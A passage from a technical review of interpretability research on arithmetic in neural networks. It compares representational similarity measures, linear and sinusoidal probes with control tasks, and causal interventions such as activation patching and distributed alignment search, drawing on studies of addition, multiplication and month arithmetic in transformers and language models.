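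In the 2025 paper, networks trained on several hard features were more similar to networks trained on several easy features than to each other, even though the easy-feature networks couldn't solve the hard tasks. Low similarity between networks trained on the same task can therefore reflect different ways of solving it. This complicates the common practice in neuroscience of treating the similarity between individuals as a ceiling on how well any model could match them, because that ceiling isn't only a measure of noise.

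### Similarity and linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA also measures how well linear readouts from two embeddings agree on average. Each number gets a random target value, independent of the others and with the same variance. Each embedding gets the linear readout that best predicts these targets under a penalty on large weights. The CKA score is the inner product of the two sets of predictions, averaged over all such random targets and normalised.

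In the three-frequency example, a linear readout can produce only waves at the embedding's frequencies. If two embeddings share no frequencies, their predictions therefore have an inner product of zero for every target. But the average over targets gives equal weight to all patterns of values across the numbers, including many that no arithmetic task needs. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing readouts for a particular target when testing a specific hypothesis.

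They also proved that if two suitably normalised representations are a small Procrustes distance apart, their readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if the Gram matrices differ along few directions. For example, if two embeddings each have k equally strong circles, share no frequencies, and are scaled so that each Gram matrix has trace 1, their Procrustes distance is always √2, the maximum. The average squared distance between their readouts is 1/k, so it falls from 1/3 with three circles to 1/20 with twenty. This is entirely because the readouts become smaller as each embedding spreads over more directions. CKA corrects for this by normalising, so it stays at 0 for any number of circles.

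*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. It treats two representations as functionally similar if later layers could use one in place of the other, often after a trained conversion between them. This conclusion seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues because they define function differently, as what the networks actually compute. Whether one representation can replace another also depends on the conversion allowed, since representations that still differ after any rotation may match under a more flexible map.

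### Comparing addition networks with multiplication networks

To compare two tasks, we need to train several networks on each from different random seeds, then score pairs within each task as well as pairs between tasks. A between-task score of 0.05 means little without the within-task scores for comparison. All the networks should also have the same architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a variant of CCA.

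Training five networks on each of two tasks gives 10 pairs within each task and 25 between them. The pairs' similarity scores aren't independent, because each network appears in nine pairs, so a significance test should shuffle the task labels across networks rather than across pairs. Ten networks can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three networks per task, there are only 10 ways to split them, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

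How the numbers in the two versions are matched can determine the result, so the matching also has to be stated. In the three-frequency example, pairing each number a in the addition version with 3ᵃ modulo 113 in the multiplication version gives a CKA of 1. The number 27 is an equally valid generator, but pairing a with 27ᵃ modulo 113 gives a CKA of 0 because the multiplication version's frequencies become 6, 24 and 29.

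Pairing each number with itself avoids this choice, but the resulting scores can fail to distinguish different tasks. Suppose that networks trained on addition or multiplication modulo 113 each have three equally strong circles with frequencies chosen at random, and that 0 has a vector of zeros in the multiplication networks, as in the Fourier analysis. Each ordinary frequency then holds 1/56 of a multiplication embedding's energy, so every addition–multiplication pair scores exactly 3/56, or about 0.054. Two addition networks score 0 about 85% of the time, but occasional matches raise their average to 3/56 as well. Comparing averages would therefore show no difference between the tasks, and most pairs of addition networks would score lower than any addition–multiplication pair.

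We can use the symmetry of addition to get around this. For each pair of networks, we rename the numbers in one of them from a to ma, try every m from 1 to 56, and keep the highest score. Because 113 is prime, for any frequency in one addition network and any frequency in the other, some m turns the first into the second, so two addition networks always score at least 1/3. Addition–multiplication pairs stay at 0.054 for every m. The margin shrinks as the number of circles grows. With seven circles, two addition networks score at least 1/7, or 0.143, though many pairs would score higher, while an addition–multiplication pair scores 0.125. A topological comparison, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied to addition networks, avoids this search when the only question is whether the vectors form the same kind of shape.

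## Probing: which quantities can be read from the vectors

To probe a network, we choose one quantity, such as a number's last digit or the carry in a multiplication, and train a small model, the probe, to predict it from the network's vectors. This tests whether we can recover that particular quantity, whereas a similarity score compares two whole arrangements of vectors. Addition and multiplication require some different intermediate quantities, so the right probe can distinguish networks whose singular values match.

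### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe takes weighted sums of the entries of a vector x. For a continuous quantity, it is ordinary linear regression. For a choice among classes, such as the ten possible last digits, it computes a score w_c · x + b_c for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers usually fit these weights by logistic regression, which turns the scores into probabilities and finds the weights that make the correct classes most probable. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer, like the MLP in a transformer.

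A linear probe with no penalty on large weights can compensate for any rotation or stretching of the vectors, so the sizes of the nonzero singular values don't affect what it can read. In the decomposition E = U S Vᵀ, the probe can produce any linear combination of the columns of U that have nonzero singular values, plus a constant, and nothing else. Probing therefore depends on these columns, which the singular value spectrum does not include.

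With a penalty on large weights, a probe's predictions depend on the singular values. Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the part of the prediction along the i-th column of U by sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ). With λ = 56, this factor is one half for each of the six directions in the three-frequency example, but it would be only 1% for a direction with a tenth of their singular value.

A probe can tell the two tasks in this example apart. In the addition version, the circle with frequency 8 has 14 points, one for each remainder after division by 14, so a linear probe can read a number's remainder perfectly. In the multiplication version, the same weights encode the remainder of the number's discrete logarithm instead. A probe for the remainder of the number itself should do no better than chance there on numbers it hasn't seen.

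Whether a number is a square modulo 113 would be a good probing target for Nguyen's multiplication network. The network's frequency 56 separates squares from non-squares, so a linear probe should find the property easily. In an addition network modulo 113 with three clean circles, the best linear readout would explain only 3/56 of the property's variance, about 5%.

### Held-out numbers, Cohen's kappa and control tasks

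When the vectors have more dimensions than there are numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on its own training examples means little. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means splitting the numbers into, say, ten groups, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every group has been the test set.

Accuracies for different quantities are also hard to compare, since guessing gives 50% for odd or even but 10% for the last digit. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With T equally common classes,

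κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

usually multiplied by 100. Chance gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100. A kappa of 85 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

Even on test data, a powerful probe may succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with each word. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task selectivity.

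The real task was to identify parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it gained almost nothing on the real task but could memorise far more. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

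Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there.

For an embedding matrix with one vector per number, testing on held-out numbers already prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising labels, because it cannot predict a random label for a number it was not trained on. Memorising can still raise the score for vectors from later layers, where the same number or sum occurs in many problems. A probe trained on some problems with the answer 57 can learn the label assigned to 57 and predict it in other problems with that answer. The analyst therefore needs to hold out whole values rather than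 individual problems, or run a control task.

### Fourier peaks without readable digits

Fu and colleagues' comparison of a transformer and an LSTM shows that a strong wave in an embedding doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a quantity from it. Their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives each number from 0 to 999 a single token. They took the Fourier transform of the number embeddings from several language models trained on the same text, and trained logistic regression probes with ten-fold cross-validation.

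All the models had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the last digit, the transformer had a kappa of 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, had 78, while the LSTM was at chance. For odd or even, the transformer scored 96 and Gated DeltaNet 95, and the LSTM was again at chance.

These figures slightly exaggerate the effect of architecture, because the transformer and Gated DeltaNet were trained with the Muon optimiser and the LSTM with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72 and Gated DeltaNet 70, still far above chance. The LSTM also had fewer parameters, 232 million against about 320 million, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower scores. Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd or even.

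The peaks can arise without any learning about arithmetic. Fu and colleagues replaced each number's vector with a single value, its count in the training text, and found the same peaks. People write round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with periods of 5 and 10. The LSTM's Fourier spectrum closely resembled that of the counts, which suggests that its embedding contains little about a number beyond how common it is.

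This also weakens the argument that models with shared spectra calculate in the same way. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared number embeddings from models in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all of them had the same 63 strongest frequencies. (The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement.) If word counts alone can produce the main peaks, models can share those peaks without sharing a method of calculation.

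### Distances between classes and spread within them

Fu and colleagues explain the gap between peaks and probes with two matrices. Sort the N numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let μᵣ be the average vector of class r and μ the average of all the vectors. The between-class scatter measures how far apart the class averages are,

S_B = (1/T) Σ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ,

and the within-class scatter measures how far the individual vectors e(n) lie from the average of their own class,

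S_W = (1/N) Σ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ.

The first sum runs over the classes and the second over all the numbers. Φ_T is the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics, which for period 10 include periods 5 and 2. Fu and colleagues prove that the diagonal entries of S_B add up to Φ_T/N. Fourier power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not the spread around them.

Their theorem has two parts. Part (i) concerns zero Fourier power, and part (ii) states that the power can be as large as we like while every linear classifier stays close to chance. The proof of part (ii) uses vectors with a single entry. It writes each number as n = Tm + r, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T, and sets

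e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With T = 10, the number 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. A controls the distance between neighbouring last digits, and B controls how much numbers with the same last digit drift apart. The table keeps A at 5 for the numbers 0 to 999 and varies B:

| B | Between-class scatter | Within-class scatter | Power at period 10 relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
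| 0.03 | 206 | 0.75 | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 5.5 | 206 | 25,206 | 83 | at most 11.7% |
| 31 | 206 | 800,753 | 2.6 | at most 11.0% |
| 50 | 206 | 2,083,125 | 1 | at most 10.9% |

With B = 0.03, e(n) lies between 35 and 38 for numbers ending in 7 and starts at 40 for those ending in 8, so a linear classifier can separate them. With B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, and the last digit cycles from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier can assign each last digit at most one interval of the line, and in any long interval, only about a tenth of the numbers end in the digit assigned to it.

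The last row also shows a weakness in the proof, which requires B to be larger than 45 here. In that range, the power at period 10 is at most about 1.2 times that of its neighbours, too little to call a peak. The proof is therefore about the amount of power, not a visible spike. The conclusion still holds for spikes, because B = 5.5 gives a peak 83 times as strong as its neighbours and a linear probe still cannot read the digits.

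According to part (i), no linear probe can beat chance if Φ_T is zero. This is true of logistic regression but not of every linear classifier. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so the power at period 2 is zero. Yet the rule "positive means odd" gets four of the six right.

Logistic regression doesn't find this rule. When the classes are equally large and have equal averages, its loss has a single lowest point, where all the weights are zero and every class gets the same probability. A chance score from logistic regression may therefore show only that the class averages coincide.

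In many dimensions, a probe can look for a direction in which the class averages differ a lot and the spread within classes is small. For a direction v, the quantity to maximise is

vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v.

Fu and colleagues found that the largest value of this ratio for the last digit was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer, although the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10. They attribute this to the condition number of S_W (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest), which was 8,569 in the LSTM and 1,048 after they added residual connections.

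A high condition number can be only part of the explanation. Stretching one direction of the transformer's embedding a hundredfold could make the condition number very large, but would not change the largest ratio or the accuracy of an unpenalised probe. The periodic signal must also lie in directions where numbers with the same last digit differ widely, as it does in the one-dimensional example.

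The theorem and the experiment also concern slightly different kinds of failure. Fu and colleagues' embeddings have 1,024 dimensions for 1,000 numbers, so unless the vectors are linearly dependent, some linear classifier can separate the last digits even in the LSTM's embedding. The probe failed on held-out numbers, so the LSTM's embedding lacks a pattern that carries over to new numbers.

### Which training data make digits readable

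To find out where the readable digits come from, Fu and colleagues changed the training text, or how much of it the transformer could see at once, and kept everything else fixed. The Fourier peaks hardly changed in any condition, but the kappa for the last digit did:

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| At most 2 | 53.0 |
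| Only 1, so no number sees another | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context all contribute to the result. The readable structure also seems useful. When Fu and colleagues trained the first and last of these models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the one trained on normal text learned much faster. However, that model had also learned more about numbers in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of readable digits.

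Training on addition alone gave a different result, which depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. With nine-digit addition, each number takes up to three tokens of three digits each. Each token of the answer is then the sum of two input tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000. Probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimisers. With three-digit addition, where every number and every sum is a single token, probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the Fourier peaks varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

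The likely reason is that single-token addition with sums below 1,000 never wraps around. As Fu and colleagues point out, nothing in the task favours a cycle of 1,000 over one of 1,111. Another comparison changed only the tokenizer. In six-digit addition, remainders were readable with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit tokens.

Probe results also depend on the base. Probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from networks trained on addition in base 15. In base 16, all the probes performed at chance, and the Fourier peaks were at seemingly arbitrary frequencies. The base-16 network may still have had circles, because a probe for a remainder can only detect waves that fit that remainder's period. For example, a network trained on addition modulo 113 can get every sum right with waves that fit neither period 2 nor period 10, and probes for odd or even and for the last digit would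 then detect little.

### Running totals and carries in multiplication

Long multiplication involves quantities that addition doesn't. To calculate 47 × 86, we start with 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4. The next column is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, so we write 4 and carry 8. The last is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, which gives 4,042. The numbers 42, 84 and 40 are running totals, each the sum of a column's partial products and the incoming carry. Each total determines the digit to write and the carry to pass on.

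*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses this total to compare two transformers with the same two-layer, four-head design, both trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. One network trained only on problems and answers. The other first saw the written-out steps of each calculation, which the researchers gradually removed during training until only the answer remained. After training, the second network got 100% of its answers right and the first about 1%, although the first still got 81% of individual digits right.

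Bai and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the running total from the vector between the second layer's attention and MLP, taken at the point where each network predicts a digit. The error was much smaller in the successful network. The failed network is a useful control because it received the same problems. If the probe could compute the total from traces of the input digits, it should have done nearly as well on both networks.

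Another test supported the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the failed network, the scores for the middle digits didn't respond to some of the input digits those digits depend on.

They then built the probe into training by giving each of two attention heads a linear readout for the running total and adding its squared error to the loss. With this addition, the small network reached 99% without seeing the written-out steps, while a 12-layer network without it still failed. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone that the small network had previously failed because it lacked the running total. But the added loss also gives the network the intermediate results as extra training data. And once a network has been trained to make the total readable, a successful probe no longer shows that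 it learned to represent the total on its own.

Bai and colleagues also found that the successful network represents the ten digits with waves. A constant and the waves with frequencies 1, 2 and 5 explained a median of 84% of the variance in the embedding and 99% in the final layer. These waves would explain 5/9 (56%) of the variance in random values on average, so the embedding result is less striking than it looks. Adding frequencies 3 and 4 necessarily made the fit perfect, because ten waves (counting the constant) can fit any values for ten digits.

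In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) got a transformer to learn four-digit multiplication without written-out steps by putting a space between the digits. Three networks with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers exactly right, compared with 1% for a single network without them. A plausible explanation is that each space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit. The spaces also give it more positions to compute with, and Satariyan and colleagues haven't yet separated the two effects.

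They plotted the vectors at the space before each digit instead of training a probe. They used PCA and diffusion maps, which arrange points by how easily one can be reached from another in short steps. For the thousands digit, the vectors after the fourth of the six layers formed a ring, and the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30 in this task, increased around it. After the last layer, the vectors were instead grouped by the digit to be written.

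When two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1. A probe that recovers many different carries is good evidence of multiplication, unless it is only detecting the size of the inputs, since larger digits tend to produce larger carries. Comparing problems with the same column sum but different carries reduces this risk.

### Failed probes and hidden information

A linear classifier can read values arranged in a ring that a linear regression can only partly recover. If the carries 0 to 30 were equally common and evenly spaced around a full ring, the best linear regression would explain only 61% of their variance, because 0 and 30 would be neighbours. A linear classifier with one class per carry could identify all of them. Bai and colleagues' regression would therefore have only partly recovered a carry stored this way.

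Fu and colleagues' scores include a similar case. Their transformer's kappa for the last digit was 85.4, or about 87% accuracy. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so that remainder can be read with at least 87% accuracy, or a kappa of about 84. But the linear probe for the remainder modulo 5 scored only 63.5. Numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 belong to the same class modulo 5, and a linear probe does poorly if they lie in separate clusters with other digits between them. The gap is larger in the three-frequency example, where a linear probe can read the remainder modulo 14 perfectly but logistic regression is exactly at chance for odd or even.

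Scores can fall well below chance. For the remainder modulo 7, the probe's kappa on GPT-2 XL was −12.8, an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. One possible reason is that nearby numbers have similar vectors, so a probe tends to give a held-out number the class of its neighbours. That class is wrong when the neighbours are less than 7 away, because two different numbers that close never have the same remainder modulo 7. On the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the same kind of probe reached a kappa of 84.4.

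Štefánik and colleagues designed a probe specifically for wave-like representations. It has one score for every number y from 0 to 999, but it doesn't learn a separate set of weights for each. It first computes linear features z_j of the vector and then sets the score for y to

Σ a_j sin(φ_j + f_j y) z_j,

where the probe learns the amplitudes a_j, the starting angles φ_j and the frequencies f_j. An ordinary linear classifier can't recognise a number missing from its training data, because it has never had a reason to give that number a high score. The sine formula supplies a score for missing numbers too. Tested on held-out numbers in everyday text, sinusoidal probes read the exact number with over 90% accuracy for most layers of six language models.

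They then tried to recover the earlier parts of numbers that span several tokens. At the last token, a sinusoidal probe identified the preceding token with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a general tool that uses a linear map to predict tokens from a layer's vector, reached at most about 50%. Someone using only TunedLens would have concluded that much of the number was missing from the vector.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. A probe can therefore fail because the new examples differ from its training examples, even if the network represents the number just as clearly.

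### Readable but unused information

A probe may also find quantities that the network doesn't use. In another of Štefánik and colleagues' tests, a language model answered 5.9% of division problems correctly. For 94.4% of the problems it got wrong, a sinusoidal probe read the correct answer from at least one layer. The model may have calculated the answer and then failed to use it, or the probe may have learned to do some of the division itself, since the two input numbers can also be read from the vectors. The probe also had one chance per layer to get each answer right.

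A control task could help decide between these explanations. The analyst could train the same probe on division prompts to read the product of the two numbers. If the probe succeeds, it is probably doing the arithmetic itself, because computing the quotient doesn't require the product.

Information can also be present at one position while the network relies on another. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the vector at the space before a digit with the vector from a problem that had the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. For the thousands digit, replacing the vector after the fifth layer changed the answer to match the new carry in 84% of cases. For the ten-thousands digit, the same replacement did so in only 15% of cases, although the carry is also represented at that position. Replacing the vector at a neighbouring space in the two preceding layers affected the ten-thousands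 digit more often, in 36–39% of cases.

In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), Maltoni and Ferrara trained the same small transformer architecture separately on addition and multiplication of seven-bit binary numbers. They measured how well the distances between a layer's vectors correlated with the differences between the numerical results. For addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the first layer of the decoder, the half of the model that produces the answer, to 0.89 in the third, then fell to 0.45 in the last. For multiplication, it was about 0.4 in the first three layers and then rose to only 0.55.

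All the test problems combined a number with itself, so for addition the result was always twice the input. The high correlation in the middle layers could therefore reflect either the input or the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara used amnesic probing to check whether the network needed this information. This method removes the probed information from the vectors and then lets the network continue. After the removal, the network could no longer add correctly. The removal can also take away other information stored in the same directions, so a fair comparison would also test the network with an equal number of random directions removed.

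## Causal interventions: which structure the network uses

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so to find out what the network does use, we have to change something inside it. If a hypothesis about the representation is right, the network's answers should change as the hypothesis predicts.

### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

If a language model completes "6+8=" with 14, an analyst can ablate one of its MLP units by setting the unit's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and then check whether the model still answers 14. If it doesn't, the unit mattered, but the test doesn't show what the unit represents.

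Activation patching needs a second prompt, such as "3+2=". The analyst runs the model on both prompts, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. Copying the whole vector at the equals sign near the end of the network should change the output from 14 to 5, because by then the vector contains the answer. Copying it very early should change nothing, because the vector doesn't yet contain any information about the numbers. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the answer forms.

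Interchange interventions replace only one quantity. Suppose that part of the vector at the equals sign stores the first number. Replacing just this part should turn 6 + 8 into 3 + 8, so the model should answer 11, which is the answer to neither prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such a part by training. It looks for k directions at right angles to one another, the columns of a matrix R, and changes the first prompt's vector h to

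h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh),

where h_donor is the vector from the second prompt. The coordinates along the k directions now come from the donor, and everything else stays the same. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R to make as many edited runs as possible give the predicted answer. The share of test pairs that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the three-frequency example, rotating a number's vector one step along all three circles is enough to tell addition from multiplication. In the addition version, this edit turns a into a + 1, so the network's answer for 5 + 4 would change from 9 to 10. In the multiplication version, it turns a into 3a, so the answer for 5 × 4 would change from 20 to 60.

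Patching only one circle can give neither the old answer nor the donor's, even when the adder uses that circle, because the patched vector doesn't belong to any number. Suppose an ideal adder that scores answers with waves, as described earlier, computes 20 + 30 modulo 112. Replacing the whole vector of 20 with that of 27 changes the answer from 50 to 57. Replacing only the circle with frequency 8 makes 100 and 112 tie for first place with a score of 2.68, ahead of 57 with 2.63 and 50 with 1.

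### Cutting down the weights of a three-task network

Singular values can't distinguish addition from multiplication, but the directions with the largest ones might still be those a network needs. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) tests this on 15 small transformers, covering three sizes and five strengths of weight decay. (The preprint is dated February 2025 but cites papers from 2026, so the year is probably a mistake.) Each network learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² together, all modulo 97, with shared layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task.

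For every matrix in the shared layers, Xu took the change in the weights between the start and end of training, kept only the directions with the largest singular values, and added the result back to the starting weights. The top 50 directions held about 88% of the change's energy, the sum of its squared singular values, but accuracy stayed near chance, which is about 1%. With 64 directions, the average accuracy over the three tasks varied widely:

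| Weight decay | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

The full networks all scored at least 97%. The spectra don't show these differences, since their entropy was about 0.87 at every strength of weight decay. The paper's summary gives a mean accuracy of about 1% with 64 directions, but the 15 values in its table average 43%.

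Xu concludes that the learned algorithm needs nearly all the directions in each matrix. A simpler possible explanation is that the cuts put random noise back into the network. Over a whole run, weight decay erases the random starting weights. In the small networks, at both the weakest and the strongest setting, decay alone would shrink a starting weight by a factor of more than a million before generalisation. The total change in each matrix therefore includes the negative of its random starting weights. Keeping only part of that change cancels only part of the starting weights, and the rest remains in the reconstructed matrix.

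The measured spectra fit this explanation. In Xu's matrices, on average, about half of the directions held 90% of the energy and 77–80% held 99%. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, the theoretical values are 51% and 77%, though the comparison is rough because some of Xu's matrices aren't square. Stronger weight decay also tends to make the final weights smaller, so the same leftover noise would do more damage, as in the table.

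Truncating the final weights instead of the change would test this. Mehendale and Chopra found that about eight directions were enough to preserve accuracy in their addition networks, which suggests that the final weights may be far more compressible than the change.

Xu also projected the total change onto the main directions of the whole training path, treating all the weights as one long vector. Five of these directions restored accuracy to 93.5–99.4%. This is partly expected, because a single direction, the total change itself, would restore the network perfectly. Each direction also spans every weight matrix, so it can cancel the random initial weights in all of them.

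In another experiment, Xu found the directions in which the gradient of each task's loss varied most and removed the top ten for that task from the final weight vector. Removing the addition directions lowered addition accuracy by 10–35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most 1 point. Xu describes the result as separation of the tasks in activation space, but the edit removes directions from the weights.

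The separate heads may account for part of this selectivity. The addition loss doesn't depend on the multiplication head, so its gradient with respect to that head is always zero, and changes to the addition head can't affect multiplication. Xu's selectivity index is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to the others, divided by the sum of the two. It was above 0.96 in all 15 networks, but Xu gives only 0.65–0.88 for the interior of the shared layers. At those values, the average damage to the other tasks is 6–21% of the damage to the target. The tasks still look fairly separate there, but less so than in the main figures.

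Xu also measured how much the three tasks' gradient directions overlap. The paper's summary gives the overlap as below 0.08, but its table lists values up to 0.12. Xu reports no control that removes an equal amount of weight along random directions.

### Changing one digit by five

Interventions on language models usually edit activations. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) began by observing that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right. Such errors would be unlikely if the model stored a number only as a single noisy quantity.

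Researchers trained a probe for each digit that maps a number's vector to one of ten points on a circle. The probes recovered every digit of 91% of held-out numbers, averaged over all but the earliest layers. To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and edited the number's vector in layer 3. Negating both coordinates of a digit's point moves it halfway around the circle, which should change the digit by 5. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

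They tried this with every number from 0 to 999:

| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An edit based on a linear probe for the number's overall value gave the intended number less than 1% of the time, and replacing the number with a random one would do so 0.1% of the time. The exact results are well above both baselines, although most edits failed to give the intended number.

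"Close" means roughly that the edited digit was off by no more than one. Two random numbers below 1,000 are within 100 of each other 19% of the time but within 1 only 0.3% of the time, so the 50% for the units digit is much stronger evidence than the 47% for the hundreds digit. Levy and Geva think the model may also store numbers in other ways, or pass some of the information on before layer 3, and either could explain the many misses.

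Also in 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models place numbers on a helix, which combines a coordinate for overall size with circles of periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. They also proposed that the model adds two numbers by turning their helices into the helix of the sum, much like the Clock method in small networks. They fitted the helix to the number vectors, then replaced the vectors with the fitted points to see whether the model could still calculate. This patch tests whether the helix preserves enough information for the calculation. To show that the circles matter, the helix has to outperform a fit with the same number of directions and no built-in periods, such as PCA.

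Such circles matter more in some models than in others. Juan and colleagues used DAS to find the directions that control an arithmetic answer. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves had 84% of the full set's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### A circle of months that does not do the adding

Language models also place the months on a circle in calendar order. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around this circle.

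The model's mistakes had already suggested the same conclusion. It was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December. If the model were rotating around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing any other month.

Feucht and colleagues then trained DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on ordinary sums such as "6+8=". In each case they looked for the starting value, the number added and the result in the vector at the prompt's last token. The first two were easiest to edit just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result just after it. Interchange intervention accuracy on the test pairs was:

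| Task | Starting value | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The calculation therefore takes place around layer 18 in all four tasks. But at the last token, probes found no reliable circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour until layers 22 to 25. There is a circle of months at the token for the month itself, and another forms later for the answer, but the network doesn't seem to use either one to add.

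Patching between tasks provided more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the sum before wrapping around, such as 14 for six months after August. It did so in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large, and the patch never made the name of a month more likely. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but patching them gave different numbers, so the model still distinguished them where the result was copied.

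Even when the model had named the wrong month, the patch revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it had calculated 30 but failed to convert it to June. In the other direction, copying the result of an ordinary sum into a question about months, weekdays or hours produced the matching answer at least 40% of the time. For months, this worked about as often as the model answered correctly without patching.

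The weekday results are harder to interpret. They fit only if the model counts Monday as 5 instead of 1, a shift that Feucht and colleagues chose after seeing the results. In another experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

To find the parts that do the adding, the researchers looked for MLP units in layer 18 whose output weights point towards the directions that DAS had found for the result of a sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

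Each of these units responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and adds to waves of the same period. Two of the units track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two made the model give more probability to numbers next to the right answer.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the waves on ordinary sums alone and used them to edit the waves in the other tasks. For "What is four months after March?", they changed the waves for 7 into those for 6, which should turn July into June. Such edits moved the model's answers towards the intended ones for months, weekdays and hours. Since this model has circular month vectors but uses ordinary addition, the geometry of the inputs would have been a poor guide to the algorithm.

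### Addition and subtraction in text and images

Juan and colleagues used DAS to test whether different operations share a representation of their answers. In Gemma4-12B, they learned a separate set of 22 directions for each of four tasks: addition and subtraction, each presented as text and as an image. Replacing a prompt's coordinates along these directions with those from a donor prompt made the model write the donor's complete answer in 69–86% of cases, depending on the task.

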